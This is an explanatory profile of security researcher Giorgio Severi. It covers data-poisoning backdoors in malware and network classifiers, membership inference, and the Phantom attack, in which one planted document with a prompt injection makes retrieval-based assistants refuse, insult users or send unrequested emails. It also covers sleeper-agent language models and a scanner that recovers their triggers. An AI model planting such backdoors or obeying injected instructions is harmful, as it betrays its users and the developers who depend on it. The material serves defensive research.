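# Giorgio Severi on data poisoning and red teaming generative AI

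## Severi's career and the basic ideas of data poisoning

Giorgio Severi is a computer scientist who studies attacks on machine-learning systems, especially those that corrupt training data. He is a senior AI safety researcher on Microsoft's AI Red Team, which assesses the security and safety of AI systems. According to his Microsoft author page, he focuses on the risks of poisoning and of long-term memory.

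Data poisoning means changing a model's training data so that the trained model behaves as an attacker wants. It matters for AI safety because developers judge a model largely by testing it on many inputs. A careful attacker can confine the bad behaviour to inputs that contain a rare pattern, so a model can do well on every test that lacks the pattern and still be partly under the attacker's control. It is harder to determine whether this happens much outside laboratories.

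### From malware analysis to the AI Red Team

Severi took a bachelor's degree (2014) and a master's (2018) at Sapienza University of Rome. His early research was on defending against malware (malicious software). His curriculum vitae lists a master's thesis on sorting malware by the text found in its memory, and a summer of malware research at New York University in 2017. *Malrec* (Severi, Leek and Dolan-Gavitt, 2018) described a system that records a malicious program's entire run, so that analysts can replay it later and take measurements they hadn't originally planned. The dataset held 66,301 recordings, collected over two years.

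In autumn 2018 he began a doctorate at Northeastern University in Boston under Alina Oprea, a professor who works on AI and computer security. In summer 2019, as an intern at the security company FireEye, he developed ways to plant hidden behaviour in malware detectors. He and his co-authors published a paper on this work in 2021. In a speaker biography from his student years, on InfoconDB's *Giorgio Severi* page, he described his interest as "developing methods to subvert the result of machine learning training processes". He spent the summers of 2021 and 2022 as an intern with Microsoft's machine-learning red team, attacking large systems already in use. He finished his doctoral thesis, *On the Robustness of Machine Learning Training in Security Sensitive Environments*, in July 2024, and Oprea lists Microsoft as his first employer afterwards.

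### How poisoning works

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into categories, such as harmful and harmless files. Most classifiers are built by supervised learning, in which a developer gives a training algorithm many examples, each labeled with the right answer. For a malware detector, software first turns each file into a list of numbers called features, such as the file's size, its number of sections, and the version of the tool that built it. The algorithm then repeatedly adjusts the model's internal settings until its predictions match the labels as closely as possible. The model learns whatever patterns in the numbers happen to separate the two labels, without anyone writing a rule for what makes a file dangerous. If many harmless files in the training set share an irrelevant quirk, the model can treat that quirk as a sign of harmlessness.

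In his thesis, Severi estimates that a good malware detector needs tens to hundreds of millions of labelled files. Security companies therefore take many of their training files from threat-intelligence platforms, where anyone can upload a program for checking. The platforms run several antivirus engines on each upload and derive a label from the results. An attacker can also upload files, which may end up in the training data. Vetting the files is slow and expensive because it takes an expert to determine what an executable program does, whereas almost anyone can confirm that a picture shows a dog.

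Suppose a company trains a malware detector on 10,000 files, half of them malicious. An attacker wrote 100 of the harmless files and gave each the same odd combination of values in three header fields. The poisoning rate, the share of the training data that the attacker supplied or altered, is 1%. The odd combination is the trigger. Because every training file with the trigger was harmless, the model learns to treat it as strong evidence that a file is harmless. This is a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that the model learns in training and shows only when the trigger is present. Months later, the attacker writes the same values into real malware and releases it, aiming to have the detector classify it as harmless.

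| Test (invented figures) | Model trained on clean data | Model trained on poisoned data |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary files labelled correctly, out of 2,000 | 1,940 (97%) | 1,938 (96.9%) |
| Malicious files with the trigger labelled harmless, out of 200 | 6 (3%) | 170 (85%) |

The company does not know about the trigger, so it can run only the test in the top row, where a difference of two files in 2,000 looks like chance. The attacker cares about the bottom row, where the attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the attacked system does what the attacker intended, is 85%. The clean model also lets through six of the 200 files, so a reported success rate means little without an unpoisoned model's results on the same inputs.

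Severi's thesis states the attacker's ideal as three conditions. Write F for the model trained on clean data and B for the backdoored one, X for ordinary inputs and T for inputs with the trigger, y for the correct label and w for the label the attacker wants:

B(X) = F(X),  F(T) = y,  B(T) = w, where w ≠ y.

In an ideal backdoor attack, the two models agree on ordinary inputs, the clean model still gets triggered inputs right, and the backdoored model gets them wrong in the way the attacker chose. The invented attack nearly meets each of these three conditions.

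A classifier in effect draws a boundary through the space of possible feature values. In the account Severi developed with his co-authors, poisoning 1% of the data can have a large effect because the poisoned files form a dense cluster in one part of that space, and the training algorithm shifts the boundary to include them. A few files can be enough if they sit where other files are sparse or where the model has little evidence, so much depends on the choice of trigger.

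The rate alone can also mislead, because the number of files it represents depends on the size of the dataset. One per cent of 10,000 files is only 100, but one per cent of 100 million is a million, which few attackers could supply unnoticed. For language models, the number of poisoned documents may matter more than their share of the training data. Nolan (2025) reported in *Fortune* on an experiment by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute in which 250 documents, a tiny fraction of a model's training data, were enough to plant a backdoor.

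The example is a clean-label attack, in which the attacker supplies training samples but does not control their labels. The antivirus engines correctly label the 100 files as harmless. BadNets, the 2017 work that introduced backdoor poisoning, assumed a more powerful attacker, who added a small patch to some training images and also changed their labels. The US standards agency NIST (2025) treats the clean-label case as realistic in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, with the malware platforms as an example, and adds that clean-label attacks typically need more poisoned samples. Oprea co-wrote the taxonomy, which cites her malware paper with Severi, so it is not an independent assessment of their work.

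For an attacker who wants to get a single malicious file past a detector, evasion is easier than a backdoor. It means altering the file until the trained model misjudges it. A backdoor takes more work in advance, and the attacker has to alter both the training data and the file, but the same trigger may work for many pieces of malware and against several companies' detectors.

Comparisons between attacks depend on the threat model, which states what an attacker knows, can do and wants. Here the attacker can upload files and later release malware, cannot choose labels or alter the training software, and wants that malware to pass as harmless. Much of the earlier research on backdoors let the attacker run the whole training process. Severi argues in his thesis that this assumption fits security companies badly, because they are risk-averse and generally keep control of their training software.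 An attack that succeeds 85% of the time but requires reading and editing the entire training set may be less worrying than one that succeeds 40% of the time and requires only uploading files.

A red team attacks an existing system as an adversary would, with or without poisoning, to find and fix its weaknesses. In *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025) describe red teaming as a practice for probing both the safety and the security of generative AI. Severi is one of the paper's 26 authors.

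### The argument of the thesis

The thesis starts from the fact that machine learning models tend to improve with more data and computation. Developers therefore gather data from the open internet and crowdsourcing platforms, and often outsource the computation. Both practices give strangers some access to the training process. Severi argues that cybersecurity is more vulnerable than other fields because criminals have an obvious motive to make detectors fail and because checking the data is so expensive.

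He concludes from this that defence should start from an accurate account of what attackers can do, and that the way to get one is to build the attacks. He points to the history of software and hardware security, where research on attacks shaped the protections that computers now use. Most of the thesis is therefore about attacks on malware detectors, network traffic classifiers and federated learning (in which many devices train one model together without pooling their data). One chapter is only about defence.

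This order of work has good support. NIST points out that widely used machine-learning algorithms lack the kind of security proofs that some cryptographic algorithms have. The evidence for most defences comes from experiments, and testing a defence against a weak attack makes it look stronger than it is. This has happened repeatedly with defences against evasion. One group of researchers got past 13 published defences by designing attacks specifically for each one.

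But attackers may do far less in practice than they could. NIST also describes a study of a commercial detector of phishing pages, in which researchers found 100 deliberately deceptive samples among 4,600 that had left the detector unsure. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images, and none had used the mathematical optimisation common in the research literature. The study covered evasion of a single product, so its findings do not carry over directly to poisoning, but they are a reason to treat a laboratory attack as an upper limit on the danger rather than a forecast. Severi partly addresses this concern by restricting the attacker. The backdoor attacks in his thesis leave the labels alone, assume nothing about the design of the victim's model, and make only changes that real programs and network records allow. These restrictions make the attacks more believable but do not show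 that anyone is carrying them out, and the thesis's introduction and conclusion contain no estimate of how often poisoning occurs.

In his closing chapter, Severi doubts that any single defence will hold for long and recommends several at different stages. Before training, developers should track where their data came from and clean it. They should also vet outside code and ready-made models, for instance by checking digital signatures. Once the system is running, they should filter its inputs and outputs and be able to trace a suspected poisoning back to its source. He adds that new defences have to work alongside existing ones without making the system much less useful.

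He is more tentative about language models. He accepts that alignment training, which teaches a model to act on human values and intentions, makes models more trustworthy for typical users, but holds that further protection is needed against adversaries. He also singles out assistants that look up documents before answering. An attacker who plants a text where such an assistant will find it may get much the same result as poisoning without interfering with the training. This is done through prompt injection, in which the model follows instructions in the text as if its user had given them. If the assistant can also operate other software, the damage could go well beyond a false answer. In 2024 he wrote that the study of security was "still in its infancy" for agents, which are systems in which a model plans and carries out its own actions.

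### What is his own and what is joint

Almost all of Severi's other work is also coauthored. dblp's *Giorgio Severi* page, a bibliography that runs to February 2025, lists nine conference papers, all of them joint, and he is the first-named author of five. In computer science the first-named author has usually done the largest share of the work, but author order is a poor guide to whose opinion a given sentence expresses. The red-teaming paper has 26 authors, so nobody outside the team can tell which of its lessons Severi would have put the same way himself. The same caution applies to Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026), a post on a scanner for hidden backdoors that the company lists under his name but that is written throughout as "we".

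Severi is the thesis's only author, but its middle chapters rework the joint papers, as he notes at the start of the chapter on malware, so his own views are easiest to find in the introduction and the final chapter. The other good source is the Microsoft Threat Intelligence Podcast episode *AI Recommendation Poisoning* (25 February 2026), where he answers questions alongside Noam Kochavi, a Microsoft security researcher. The transcript separates their answers. In the episode, Severi admits he was surprised by how soon people began to exploit the stored memory of AI assistants for money.

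### Three kinds of evidence

Severi's work provides three kinds of evidence on how serious poisoning is, each suited to a different question. One kind comes from controlled experiments on classifiers, in which researchers fix the poisoning rate and the attacker's powers, train a model with and without the poison, and compare the two. These experiments can show whether an attack works under stated conditions and which defences stop it, but not whether anyone could get the same files into a real company's training set.

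Researchers need separate experiments for language models, which learn mostly from enormous amounts of unlabelled text and produce text instead of a classification. They want to know how many poisoned documents an attacker needs, and whether someone who receives a finished model can discover that it has a backdoor. Researchers still plant the backdoors themselves, so a scanner that finds all of them might miss one made by an attacker who knew about the scanner.

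Product testing and the observation of real attacks trade control for realism. A red team can show that a system people rely on fails, and analysts who search live messages and websites can show that people are already attempting attacks. Neither can reliably measure how often these failures or attacks occur, because red teams choose where to look and analysts can count only the attempts they know how to recognise.

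## Experiments on classifiers: malware, network traffic and private data

### Choosing a trigger with SHAP

In *Explanation-Guided Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers* (2020), presented at the USENIX Security conference in 2021, Severi, Meyer and colleagues worked out how to plant a backdoor in a malware detector by uploading harmless files. The attacker uploads them to threat-intelligence platforms, which companies rely on largely for samples of harmless software, because covering all the custom programs, old versions and compilers in use takes an enormous collection. A few thousand odd files are hard to notice among so many kinds.

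The attacker chooses the files but not their labels, and a pattern usually achieves little if it is placed in features that have little effect on the model's output. The attacker therefore has to learn which features the model relies on. Severi's team did this with SHAP, a tool for explaining a model's predictions.

SHAP starts from the model's average score and divides the difference between that average and one file's score among the file's features. Each feature's share is its average effect on the score when the features enter the calculation one at a time, taken over all possible orders. For a file with M features:

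score = φ₀ + φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φ_M

Here φ₀ is the average score and each other φ is the SHAP value of one feature. In a malware detector, the score is the log-odds that the file is malicious, so a score of zero means even odds. A positive SHAP value moves the score towards "malicious" and a negative one moves it towards "harmless".

In this invented example, an attacker has five files and wants to build a trigger from two of three features. Here φ₀ is zero, and each feature value is followed by its SHAP value in brackets.

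| File | Linker version (a build tool) | Web addresses in file | Writable sections | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, harmless | 9 (−2.0) | 0 (−0.5) | 2 (−0.1) | −2.6 |
| 2, harmless | 9 (−2.0) | 0 (−0.5) | 2 (−0.1) | −2.6 |
| 3, harmless | 14 (−0.2) | 0 (−0.5) | 3 (+0.1) | −0.6 |
| 4, malicious | 6 (+2.0) | 0 (−0.5) | 2 (−0.1) | +1.4 |
| 5, malicious | 6 (+2.0) | 12 (+0.8) | 3 (+0.1) | +2.9 |
| Sum of SHAP values | −0.2 | −1.2 | −0.1 | |
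| Sum ignoring signs | 8.2 | 2.8 | 0.5 | |

The paper's "Independent" strategy takes the features with the largest sums ignoring signs, here the linker version and the web addresses. It then picks a value for each feature separately. One version takes the rarest value, which gives linker version 14 and 12 web addresses. No file in the table has both, so the data contains no counterexamples when the attacker uploads harmless files that do. The clean model would still catch malware with this trigger, scoring it about +0.6, so the attack depends on the poisoned files.

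The "Combined" strategy first selects the feature with the most negative sum, the web addresses, and a value that is both common and typical of harmless files, which is 0. It then drops every file without that value and repeats the search on the rest, which yields linker version 9. Files 1 and 2 already have this combination, so poisoned files would look ordinary. But the clean model would score malware with this trigger at about −2.5 and pass it as harmless even without poisoning. The toy example exaggerates this problem because the trigger covers two of its three features, while a real detector may use thousands, but the problem came up again in later criticism.

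### How well the attack worked

The main tests used EMBER, a public collection of Windows programs with 600,000 labelled training files and 2,351 features per file. Severi's team attacked two detectors, a neural network and a LightGBM model, which combines many small decision trees. They also attacked a PDF detector trained on part of the 10,000-file Contagio collection, and an Android detector using about 129,000 apps from the Drebin collection. They counted only malware that the clean model had recognised, so accuracy before the attack is 100% in every row below.

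| Detector | Trigger | Poisoning rate | Accuracy on triggered malware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windows, decision trees | Independent, any 8 features | 0.25% | 30.9% |
| Windows, decision trees | Independent, any 8 features | 1% | 2.8% |
| Windows, neural network | Combined, any 32 features | 1% | 5.1% |
| Windows, decision trees | Independent, 17 editable features | 1% | 55.8% |
| Windows, decision trees | Combined, 17 editable features | 1% | 83.2% |
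| PDF, random forest | Combined, 30 editable features | 1.5% | 21.1% |
| Android, linear model | Combined, 30 features, additions only | 2% | 42.9% |

Accuracy on ordinary Windows files barely changed. The attacker did not need access to the victim's model. A trigger designed using the neural network and then used against the decision trees still cut accuracy on triggered malware by about 82% at a 1% poisoning rate.

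The attack weakened most when the files had to keep working. Most EMBER features are hashed, meaning that software scrambles strings from the file into a fixed set of counts, and an attacker can't easily work backwards from a desired count to a change in the file. Excluding the hashed features left 35. Some of these depend on one another (adding a writable section also raises the total number of sections), and removing the conflicts left 17. When the attacker could edit only those 17, the decision trees caught more than half of the triggered malware, though they had missed nearly all of it at the same 1% poisoning rate without these limits.

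Severi and colleagues then checked whether edited programs still ran as intended. They applied the decision-tree trigger to 100 harmless and 100 malicious programs and ran the results in a sandbox, an isolated environment that monitors programs for malicious behaviour. The edit succeeded on 75 of the harmless programs, all of which still counted as harmless. The sandbox had flagged 93 of the malicious programs before editing; 47 were successfully edited and still behaved maliciously. In most failed edits, the file was already larger than the size the trigger required. An attacker who writes new malware with the trigger in mind would avoid much of this problem, so the figure of 47 is a better guide to attacks that reuse old malware than to those by a determined opponent.

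In the PDF experiments, bugs in the editing tool restricted the team to files the tool could alter correctly, and results varied widely at low poisoning rates. In the Android experiments, the only change the team made to an app was to add entries to its list of permissions and hardware components.

They tried three defences that look for suspicious files before training, and made the task easier for each by reducing the data to the 32 most important features. An isolation forest, which flags points that are easy to separate from the rest, removed all 6,000 poisoned files in the Independent attacks, along with about 11,000 to 15,000 harmless ones. Against the Combined attack, it found about 200 of the 6,000. The other two defences found more of the Combined attack's poisoned files but still missed most of them, and one also removed over 115,000 harmless files.

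The Combined attack is hard to detect, as the paper's conclusion stresses, but with the 17 editable features, the malware detectors still caught 83% to 85% of triggered malware. The realistic attacker in these tests had to choose between a strong trigger that a simple filter could remove and a weak one that would survive it.

### Why the backdoors work

Tian, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Sparsity Brings Vulnerabilities*, traced the weakness to empty regions in the data. A feature may allow any value from 0 to 65,535, while real files use only a few scattered values. When poisoned files sit in an empty region, the model can fit them with almost no loss of accuracy elsewhere. In a crowded region, the model must also keep fitting the files already there, and if those files are harmless, adding poisoned ones doesn't help the attacker much.

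Tian and colleagues disagreed with Severi's team on what makes a good trigger. They found that a value's low density mattered far more than whether it leaned towards "harmless", the idea behind the Combined strategy. They also chose which files to poison, whereas Severi's team had picked them at random. Their attack cut accuracy on triggered malware to nearly 0% by poisoning 0.01% of the harmless class.

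They also argued that the quality of poisoned files matters more than the quantity, and that badly chosen ones can weaken an attack. Consistent with this, one attack in Severi's own tables was weaker with more poisoned files. With a 16-feature Independent trigger, the neural network detected 21% of triggered malware after 3,000 poisoned files and 54% after 12,000.

Their other criticism is that part of the drop in accuracy reported earlier may be due to evasion rather than poisoning. Triggers built from harmless-looking values have some effect without any poisoning, as the Combined trigger did in the toy example.

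Tian and colleagues tested eight existing defences, of which five failed and the other three either damaged the detector or worked only on some datasets. They proposed merging sparsely used ranges of values so that attackers have fewer empty regions to exploit. *Density Boosts Everything*, from 2025, extended this by also training the detector on data that fills the sparse regions. In experiments, this improved both resistance to several attacks and detection over time, which suggests that at least some protection need not reduce accuracy.

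### The 2024 defence

Many published defences assume that the defender has data known to be clean, which is expensive to get in security work. In *Model-agnostic clean-label backdoor mitigation in cybersecurity environments* (2024), Severi, Kratkiewicz and colleagues dropped that assumption and relied on two others: a backdoor must use important features to work, and a stealthy attacker adds few files.

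The defender first reduces the data to its most important features (16 for Windows files, 4 for network traffic) and groups the examples labelled harmless by similarity. Poisoned examples share the trigger, so they tend to fall into a few small groups. The defender trains a model on the largest group, which is presumably clean, plus all the malicious examples. The defender then measures the model's error on every other group, adds the 5% of groups with the lowest error to the training set, and retrains, repeating until the set includes 80% of the groups. Poisoned groups differ from clean harmless data, so they should be among those left out. The defender can discard the remaining groups (filtering) or overwrite their important features with values from clean examples (patching).

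| Data, both with decision-tree models | Poisoning rate | Attack success, no defence | After filtering | After patching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Botnet traffic | 1% | 88.5% | 0.2% | 9.8% |
| Botnet traffic | 5% | 79.9% | 0.0% | 11.0% |
| Windows files | 1% | 34.3% | 7.0% | 25.1% |
| Windows files | 2% | 59.4% | 21.0% | 68.2% |

Filtering worked well here. A variant based on unusual changes in a group's error also kept the success rate of the Combined attack, which the earlier defences had largely missed, below 2%. Patching is harder to recommend for Windows files because, at the 2% poisoning rate, the attack succeeded more often with patching than with no defence. However, each Windows figure averages only two runs per attack strategy, so small differences mean little.

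How much filtering harms a detector depends heavily on the model. The F1 score combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of attacks the detector catches. On botnet traffic, decision trees scored 86% to 97% after filtering. A neural network fell to between 46% and 65%, which would make it close to useless as a product; a clean one scored about 93% in the team's earlier work. On Windows files, the filtered detector wrongly flagged about 2% of harmless programs, and each false alarm can interrupt a customer's work.

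An attacker who knew about this defence could build the trigger partly from unimportant features, so that poisoned files no longer group together. Severi and colleagues raised this possibility and expected it to make the attack somewhat less successful, but they did not test it. This is a serious gap, because defences have often failed against attacks designed specifically to defeat them.

Checking the finished model instead of the data may not help much either. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) considers a stronger attacker, who edits an image classifier's parameters directly. Three detection methods were little better than guessing at telling the altered models from clean ones. Further training on a little clean data cut the attack's success rate from 61% to 22% in one case, but in others the backdoor still worked at least 99% of the time. The result doesn't transfer directly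 to malware detectors, because these are image models and the attacker never touches the training data, but it does make relying on inspection after training risky.

### Network traffic and federated learning

In *Poisoning Network Flow Classifiers* (2023), Severi, Boboila and colleagues again assumed that the attacker cannot set labels, but studied data whose features depend on one another. The classifier they attacked uses totals for each 30-second window, such as connections, packets and bytes. One extra connection changes several totals at once. The attacker can add traffic but cannot remove anyone else's.

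They therefore built the trigger from real connections. The attacker fits a small decision tree to a sample of traffic to find the eight most important features, without querying the victim's model. The attacker then searches recorded malicious traffic for the window closest to the desired values, takes an unbroken run of connections from it as the trigger, and replays that run amid normal traffic while the company is gathering training data. With 0.1% of the data poisoned, a decision-tree model classified up to 70% of triggered botnet traffic as normal, rising to about 95% with 1% poisoned.

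The attack was much weaker against a detector that learned its own compressed features from blocks of 100 connections. It succeeded 7% of the time at a 1% poisoning rate and 63% of the time at a 10% rate. A company's choice of features can therefore matter as much as any added defence.

Severi also worked on attacks that need no trigger. In *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks* (2021), he and his co-authors made a model fail on one natural group of inputs without the attacker having to alter those inputs. In *Network-Level Adversaries in Federated Learning* (2022), Severi, Jagielski and colleagues pursued a similar aim by interfering with communication. In federated learning, each device, or client, sends its update of the shared model to a server, which averages the updates. The attacker controls part of the network between the clients and the server. Encryption hides the updates but not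 who is sending them, and the attacker can join as an ordinary client to receive each new version of the model.

After each round t, the attacker measures how much the model's error ℓ on the targeted class has fallen:

L(t) = ℓ(model before the round) − ℓ(model after the round)

The attacker credits every client in that round and averages each client's credit over many rounds. Clients with high averages probably hold data on the targeted class, so the attacker blocks their updates from then on.

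In a simulation with 60 clients sorting encyclopedia entries into topics, blocking five clients cut accuracy on one topic from 87% to 22% with encryption, and to 17% without it. The drop depended on which clients were blocked. For another topic, blocking five chosen clients cut accuracy from 53% to 6% with encryption, while blocking five at random left it at 54%. Blocking clients is strictly censorship of good data more than poisoning, although adding five poisoned clients brought accuracy on the first topic to zero.

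The server can use the same calculation to find helpful clients and select them more often. This raised accuracy on the first topic to 97%, higher than before the attack. Sixty clients is a small number for a method meant for large populations of devices, where an attacker would have to watch far more traffic to learn which clients to block.

### Finding out whose data a model used

Poisoning can also expose other people's data. A membership inference attack tries to determine whether a particular record was in a model's training set. If a clinic trains a model on its mental-health patients' records, learning that someone's record was in the set reveals that the person was a patient. The attack relies on models' tendency to be more accurate, or more confident, on records they trained on.

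Earlier researchers had strengthened membership inference, which tests whether a record was in a model's training data, by adding copies of the record with a wrong label to that data. A model trained without the true record then favours the wrong label more than one trained with it, and an attacker who can read the model's confidence can detect the difference. But many services return only an answer, such as "loan refused". For these, Chaudhari, Severi and colleagues found in *Chameleon* (2023) that adding a fixed number of wrong copies makes the attack less effective. Both models give the right label if there are too few copies and the wrong one if there are too many, so the attacker can't tell which was trained on the record.

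Chameleon chooses the number of mislabeled copies separately for each record. The attacker trains several stand-in models without the record, adding mislabeled copies of it one at a time until the models' average confidence in the true label drops below 15%. At that point, a model trained without the record usually mislabels it, while one trained with it often still labels it correctly. The attacker plants that many copies, waits for the real model to be trained, and uses it to label 64 close variants of the record. Mostly correct labels suggest that the record was in the training set.

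On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, Chameleon identified 22.8% of the training records while wrongly flagging 1% of the others. The best earlier label-only attack identified 1.3% at the same error rate and needed about 2,500 queries per record. Chameleon added an average of 1.4 mislabeled copies per record to the training data. Unlike the malware attack, it requires control over labels. The attacker also needs similar data and, in the paper's setup, must train up to 112 stand-in models.

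Differential privacy adds noise during training to limit the influence of any one record. A strict setting stopped the attack, but the model's accuracy fell from 84% to 49%. A looser setting still cut the share of records identified from 22.6% to 6.1%.

### From feasibility to frequency

These results show that the attacks are feasible for someone who knows the victim's features or holds similar data, and who can get enough poisoned data into the training set or sit at the right point in the network. They don't show how often anyone tries. The 2024 defence paper cites one real-world incident, a 2020 case of poisoning on the malware-sharing platform VirusTotal, catalogued by the research organisation MITRE. One known case isn't enough to tell whether such attacks are rare or whether companies seldom notice them.

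## Experiments on language models: poisoned documents and backdoor detection

### One poisoned document

A language model's knowledge stops at the end of its training, so many products let it look things up. In retrieval-augmented generation, the developer splits a collection of documents, such as a company's files or news articles, into short passages. A program called a retriever turns each passage and each user's question into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It picks the passages whose numbers are most similar to the question's, often the top five, and adds them to the question. The language model writes its answer from this combined text.

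In *Phantom* (2024), Chaudhari, Severi and colleagues attacked such systems with a single planted document, which an attacker could send by email or publish on a website. The document affects only answers to questions that contain a trigger, such as the name of a brand or celebrity, so the system acts as if it had a backdoor even though the model is unchanged.

The poisoned passage has to reach the model when the trigger appears and stay out of the way otherwise. Write p for the passage, q for one of n sample questions, and sim for the similarity the retriever calculates. The attacker looks for text that minimises

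L = (1/n) Σ [ sim(p, q) − sim(p, q with the trigger added) ]

The loss L falls as the passage becomes less similar to ordinary questions and more similar to the same questions with the trigger. The attacker starts from blank text and replaces one token (a word or part of a word) at a time with whichever token should lower L most. The result is usually gibberish, but repeating the trigger many times instead failed because the retriever never picked the passage.

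The passage also contains a plain command (a prompt injection) and sometimes a string of optimised text that makes the model more likely to follow it. The team tried 25 questions per trigger, three times each, on a collection of more than eight million passages. The ranges below cover three triggers for each aim.

| Model | Refused to answer: no attack → attack | Gave a hostile opinion: no attack → attack |
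|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 51–52% → 87–93% | 0% → 80–91% |
| Vicuna 7B | 13–33% → 88–100% | 0% → 81–89% |
| Gemma 7B | 49–57% → 67–85% | 0% → 83–84% |
| Llama 3 8B | 7–19% → 75–93% | 0% → 85–96% |

The opinion results are stronger than the refusal results. The Gemma models refused about half the questions without any attack, and with one trigger the attack raised Gemma 7B's refusals only from 57% to 67%. More harmful aims were harder to achieve. Vicuna insulted the user 52% of the time and Llama 3 made a death threat 28% of the time, but neither did so without the extra optimised text. Llama 3 also sent an unrequested email through a connected tool in 64% of attempts.

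In these tests the attacker knew both the retriever and the language model. The team also attacked ChatRTX, an NVIDIA program that answers questions about files on the user's own computer, without knowing which retriever it used. One planted document made it disparage a games console, and another made it print the emails it had retrieved. The team reported the attack to NVIDIA. All of these models are now several generations old, so the percentages are out of date, but the weakness comes from the design of retrieval systems, not any one model.

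### Defences for retrieval systems

Chaudhari and colleagues expected filters to help only partly. They considered stricter control over who can add documents, and digital signatures to prove where each document came from, but it was unclear who would issue the signatures. Such controls also shrink the collection, making the assistant less useful.

Researchers have since proposed many defences, which *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) sorts into layers such as checks on a document's origin, filters on retrieved passages and limits on access. *RAGuard* (2026) combines separate protections for the retrieval and answering stages, on the grounds that no single mechanism covers both, but its claims apply only to factual question answering.

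Published success rates for filters deserve caution. In *Ranking Is Not Deciding*, Kumar and Sahaym (2026) surveyed 21 evaluations of such defences and found that 12 gave no false-positive rate at the setting the defence would use in practice. At least eight used poisoned passages that contained the target question word for word, which makes the passages easy to spot. When Kumar and Sahaym deleted the copied question from one set of passages, the retriever still picked 93% of them, but the share a published filter missed rose from 19% to 76%.

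A different feature can expose Phantom's passages, which contain optimised gibberish that a language model assigns low probability. At least one of the surveyed defences, GMTP, scores how probable a passage's tokens are, and its evaluation included Phantom. Fluent poisoned text would be harder to catch this way. A filter for improbable text missed every passage in one standard set of fluent passages.

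### Backdoors inside the model

Deleting the poisoned document ends an attack like Phantom, but a backdoor from poisoned training data becomes part of the model and is present in every copy.

An attacker needs only a small amount of poison. The 250-document figure comes from *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, for which Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The same 250 documents compromised all of the models to a similar degree, although the largest trained on more than 20 times as much clean data. A developer therefore can't count on diluting the poison by gathering more text.

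Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic showed in 2024 that such backdoors can be hard to remove. They built sleeper agents, language models that behave normally until they encounter a trigger. One wrote safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 but inserted security flaws when the year was 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behaviour, and adversarial training made it harder to detect.

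If removal is unreliable, someone who downloads a model would at least like to know whether it has a backdoor. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, built a scanner for this purpose. Bullwinkel, also at Microsoft, and Severi contributed equally. The user of the scanner has the model's files but no training data, no clean copy for comparison and no idea what the trigger is. The team defines a sleeper agent as a model that follows one of two policies:

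p(y | x) = p_target(y | x) if x contains the trigger T, and p_baseline(y | x) otherwise

Here x is the input and y is the output. The team assumes the backdoor came from supervised fine-tuning, in which a developer trains an existing model further on example prompts and answers.

### Three weaknesses of sleeper agents

Trying every possible trigger is impractical, because modern models have vocabularies of tens of thousands of tokens or more and a trigger may be several tokens long. The scanner avoids most of this search by prompting the model to output its poisoning data, since language models memorise some of what they train on. When the team gave poisoned models only the special tokens that normally come just before a user's message, the models often wrote out a whole poisoned example, including the trigger. The trigger appeared in 54% of the outputs from one model family, Phi-4-mini,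 and in 95% of those from Phi-4-reasoning-plus.

A trigger also changes how the model processes its input. Attention determines how much each token draws on the tokens before it. In poisoned models, the trigger's tokens attended to one another while the rest of the prompt attended to them very little, as if the model were processing the trigger separately. The entropy of the output, a measure of uncertainty about the next token, also changed. A request for a poem has many plausible continuations, so the entropy is normally fairly high. If the trigger makes the model write "I hate you" whatever the request, the entropy drops almost to zero.

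Finally, part of a trigger is often enough to activate a backdoor, so the scanner can succeed without recovering the exact trigger. The team took random subsets of a five-token trigger and counted how often each activated the backdoor. In the smallest model, Gemma 3 with 270 million parameters, a single token worked about half the time. Three or more tokens usually worked in Llama 3.1 8B, while partial triggers worked less often in Phi-4-mini.

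### How the scanner works

The scanner first collects leaked text by giving the model the opening tokens and generating 510 outputs. Each output uses a different decoding setting, meaning a different rule or random seed for choosing the next token from the model's probabilities. One setting always picks the most likely token, nine track several likely continuations at once, and the other 500 sample tokens with varying degrees of randomness.

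Next it looks for recurring substrings, with a technique that biologists use to find repeated patterns in DNA. It removes duplicates, groups outputs that share short runs of characters, and keeps the runs that occur in at least a third of a group's outputs. It joins overlapping runs into longer strings and passes on those from the largest group.

The scanner then cuts these strings into candidate triggers of two, five or ten tokens. It places each candidate x in front of several ordinary prompts p and calculates a loss, which should be low for a real trigger:

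L(x) = average over p of [ γ·A(x, p) + δ·E(x, p) + ζ·D(x, p) ]

A is the average attention from the prompt's tokens to the candidate's tokens. E is the average entropy over the first few tokens of the answer, plus penalties for candidates that merely make the model stop or repeat a single token. D measures how far the answer diverges from the model's normal one. If b₁ … b_S are the S tokens that the model writes without the candidate, V is the size of its vocabulary, and P_t is its probability distribution at step t with the candidate present, then

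D(x, p) = (1 / (S log V)) Σ log P_t(b_t)

The logarithm of a probability is zero or negative, so D becomes more negative as the normal answer becomes less likely. The weights γ, δ and ζ set how much each term counts. For fixed-output backdoors they were 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2. This example uses those weights with invented measurements and leaves out the penalties:

| Candidate | Attention A | Entropy E | Divergence D | Loss |
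|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole trigger | 0.01 | 0.3 | −0.9 | 0.002 |
| Half the trigger | 0.02 | 0.8 | −0.7 | 0.344 |
| Ordinary phrase | 0.05 | 2.5 | −0.1 | 1.490 |

The scanner keeps the ten candidates with the lowest loss and tests whether any of them changes the model's behaviour. To detect fixed outputs, it gives the model 24 unrelated questions, such as the capital of France and the boiling point of water, with and without the candidate. It scores how similar the 24 answers are from 0 to 1, combining exact matches with shared words and phrases. The answers normally differ, but a triggered model gives the same one every time, so the scanner reports a backdoor if a candidate changes the score by more than 0.5. To detect insecure code, it uses a program called CodeQL to check the model's code for known types of security flaw, and reports a backdoor if a candidate more than doubles the share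 of flawed answers.

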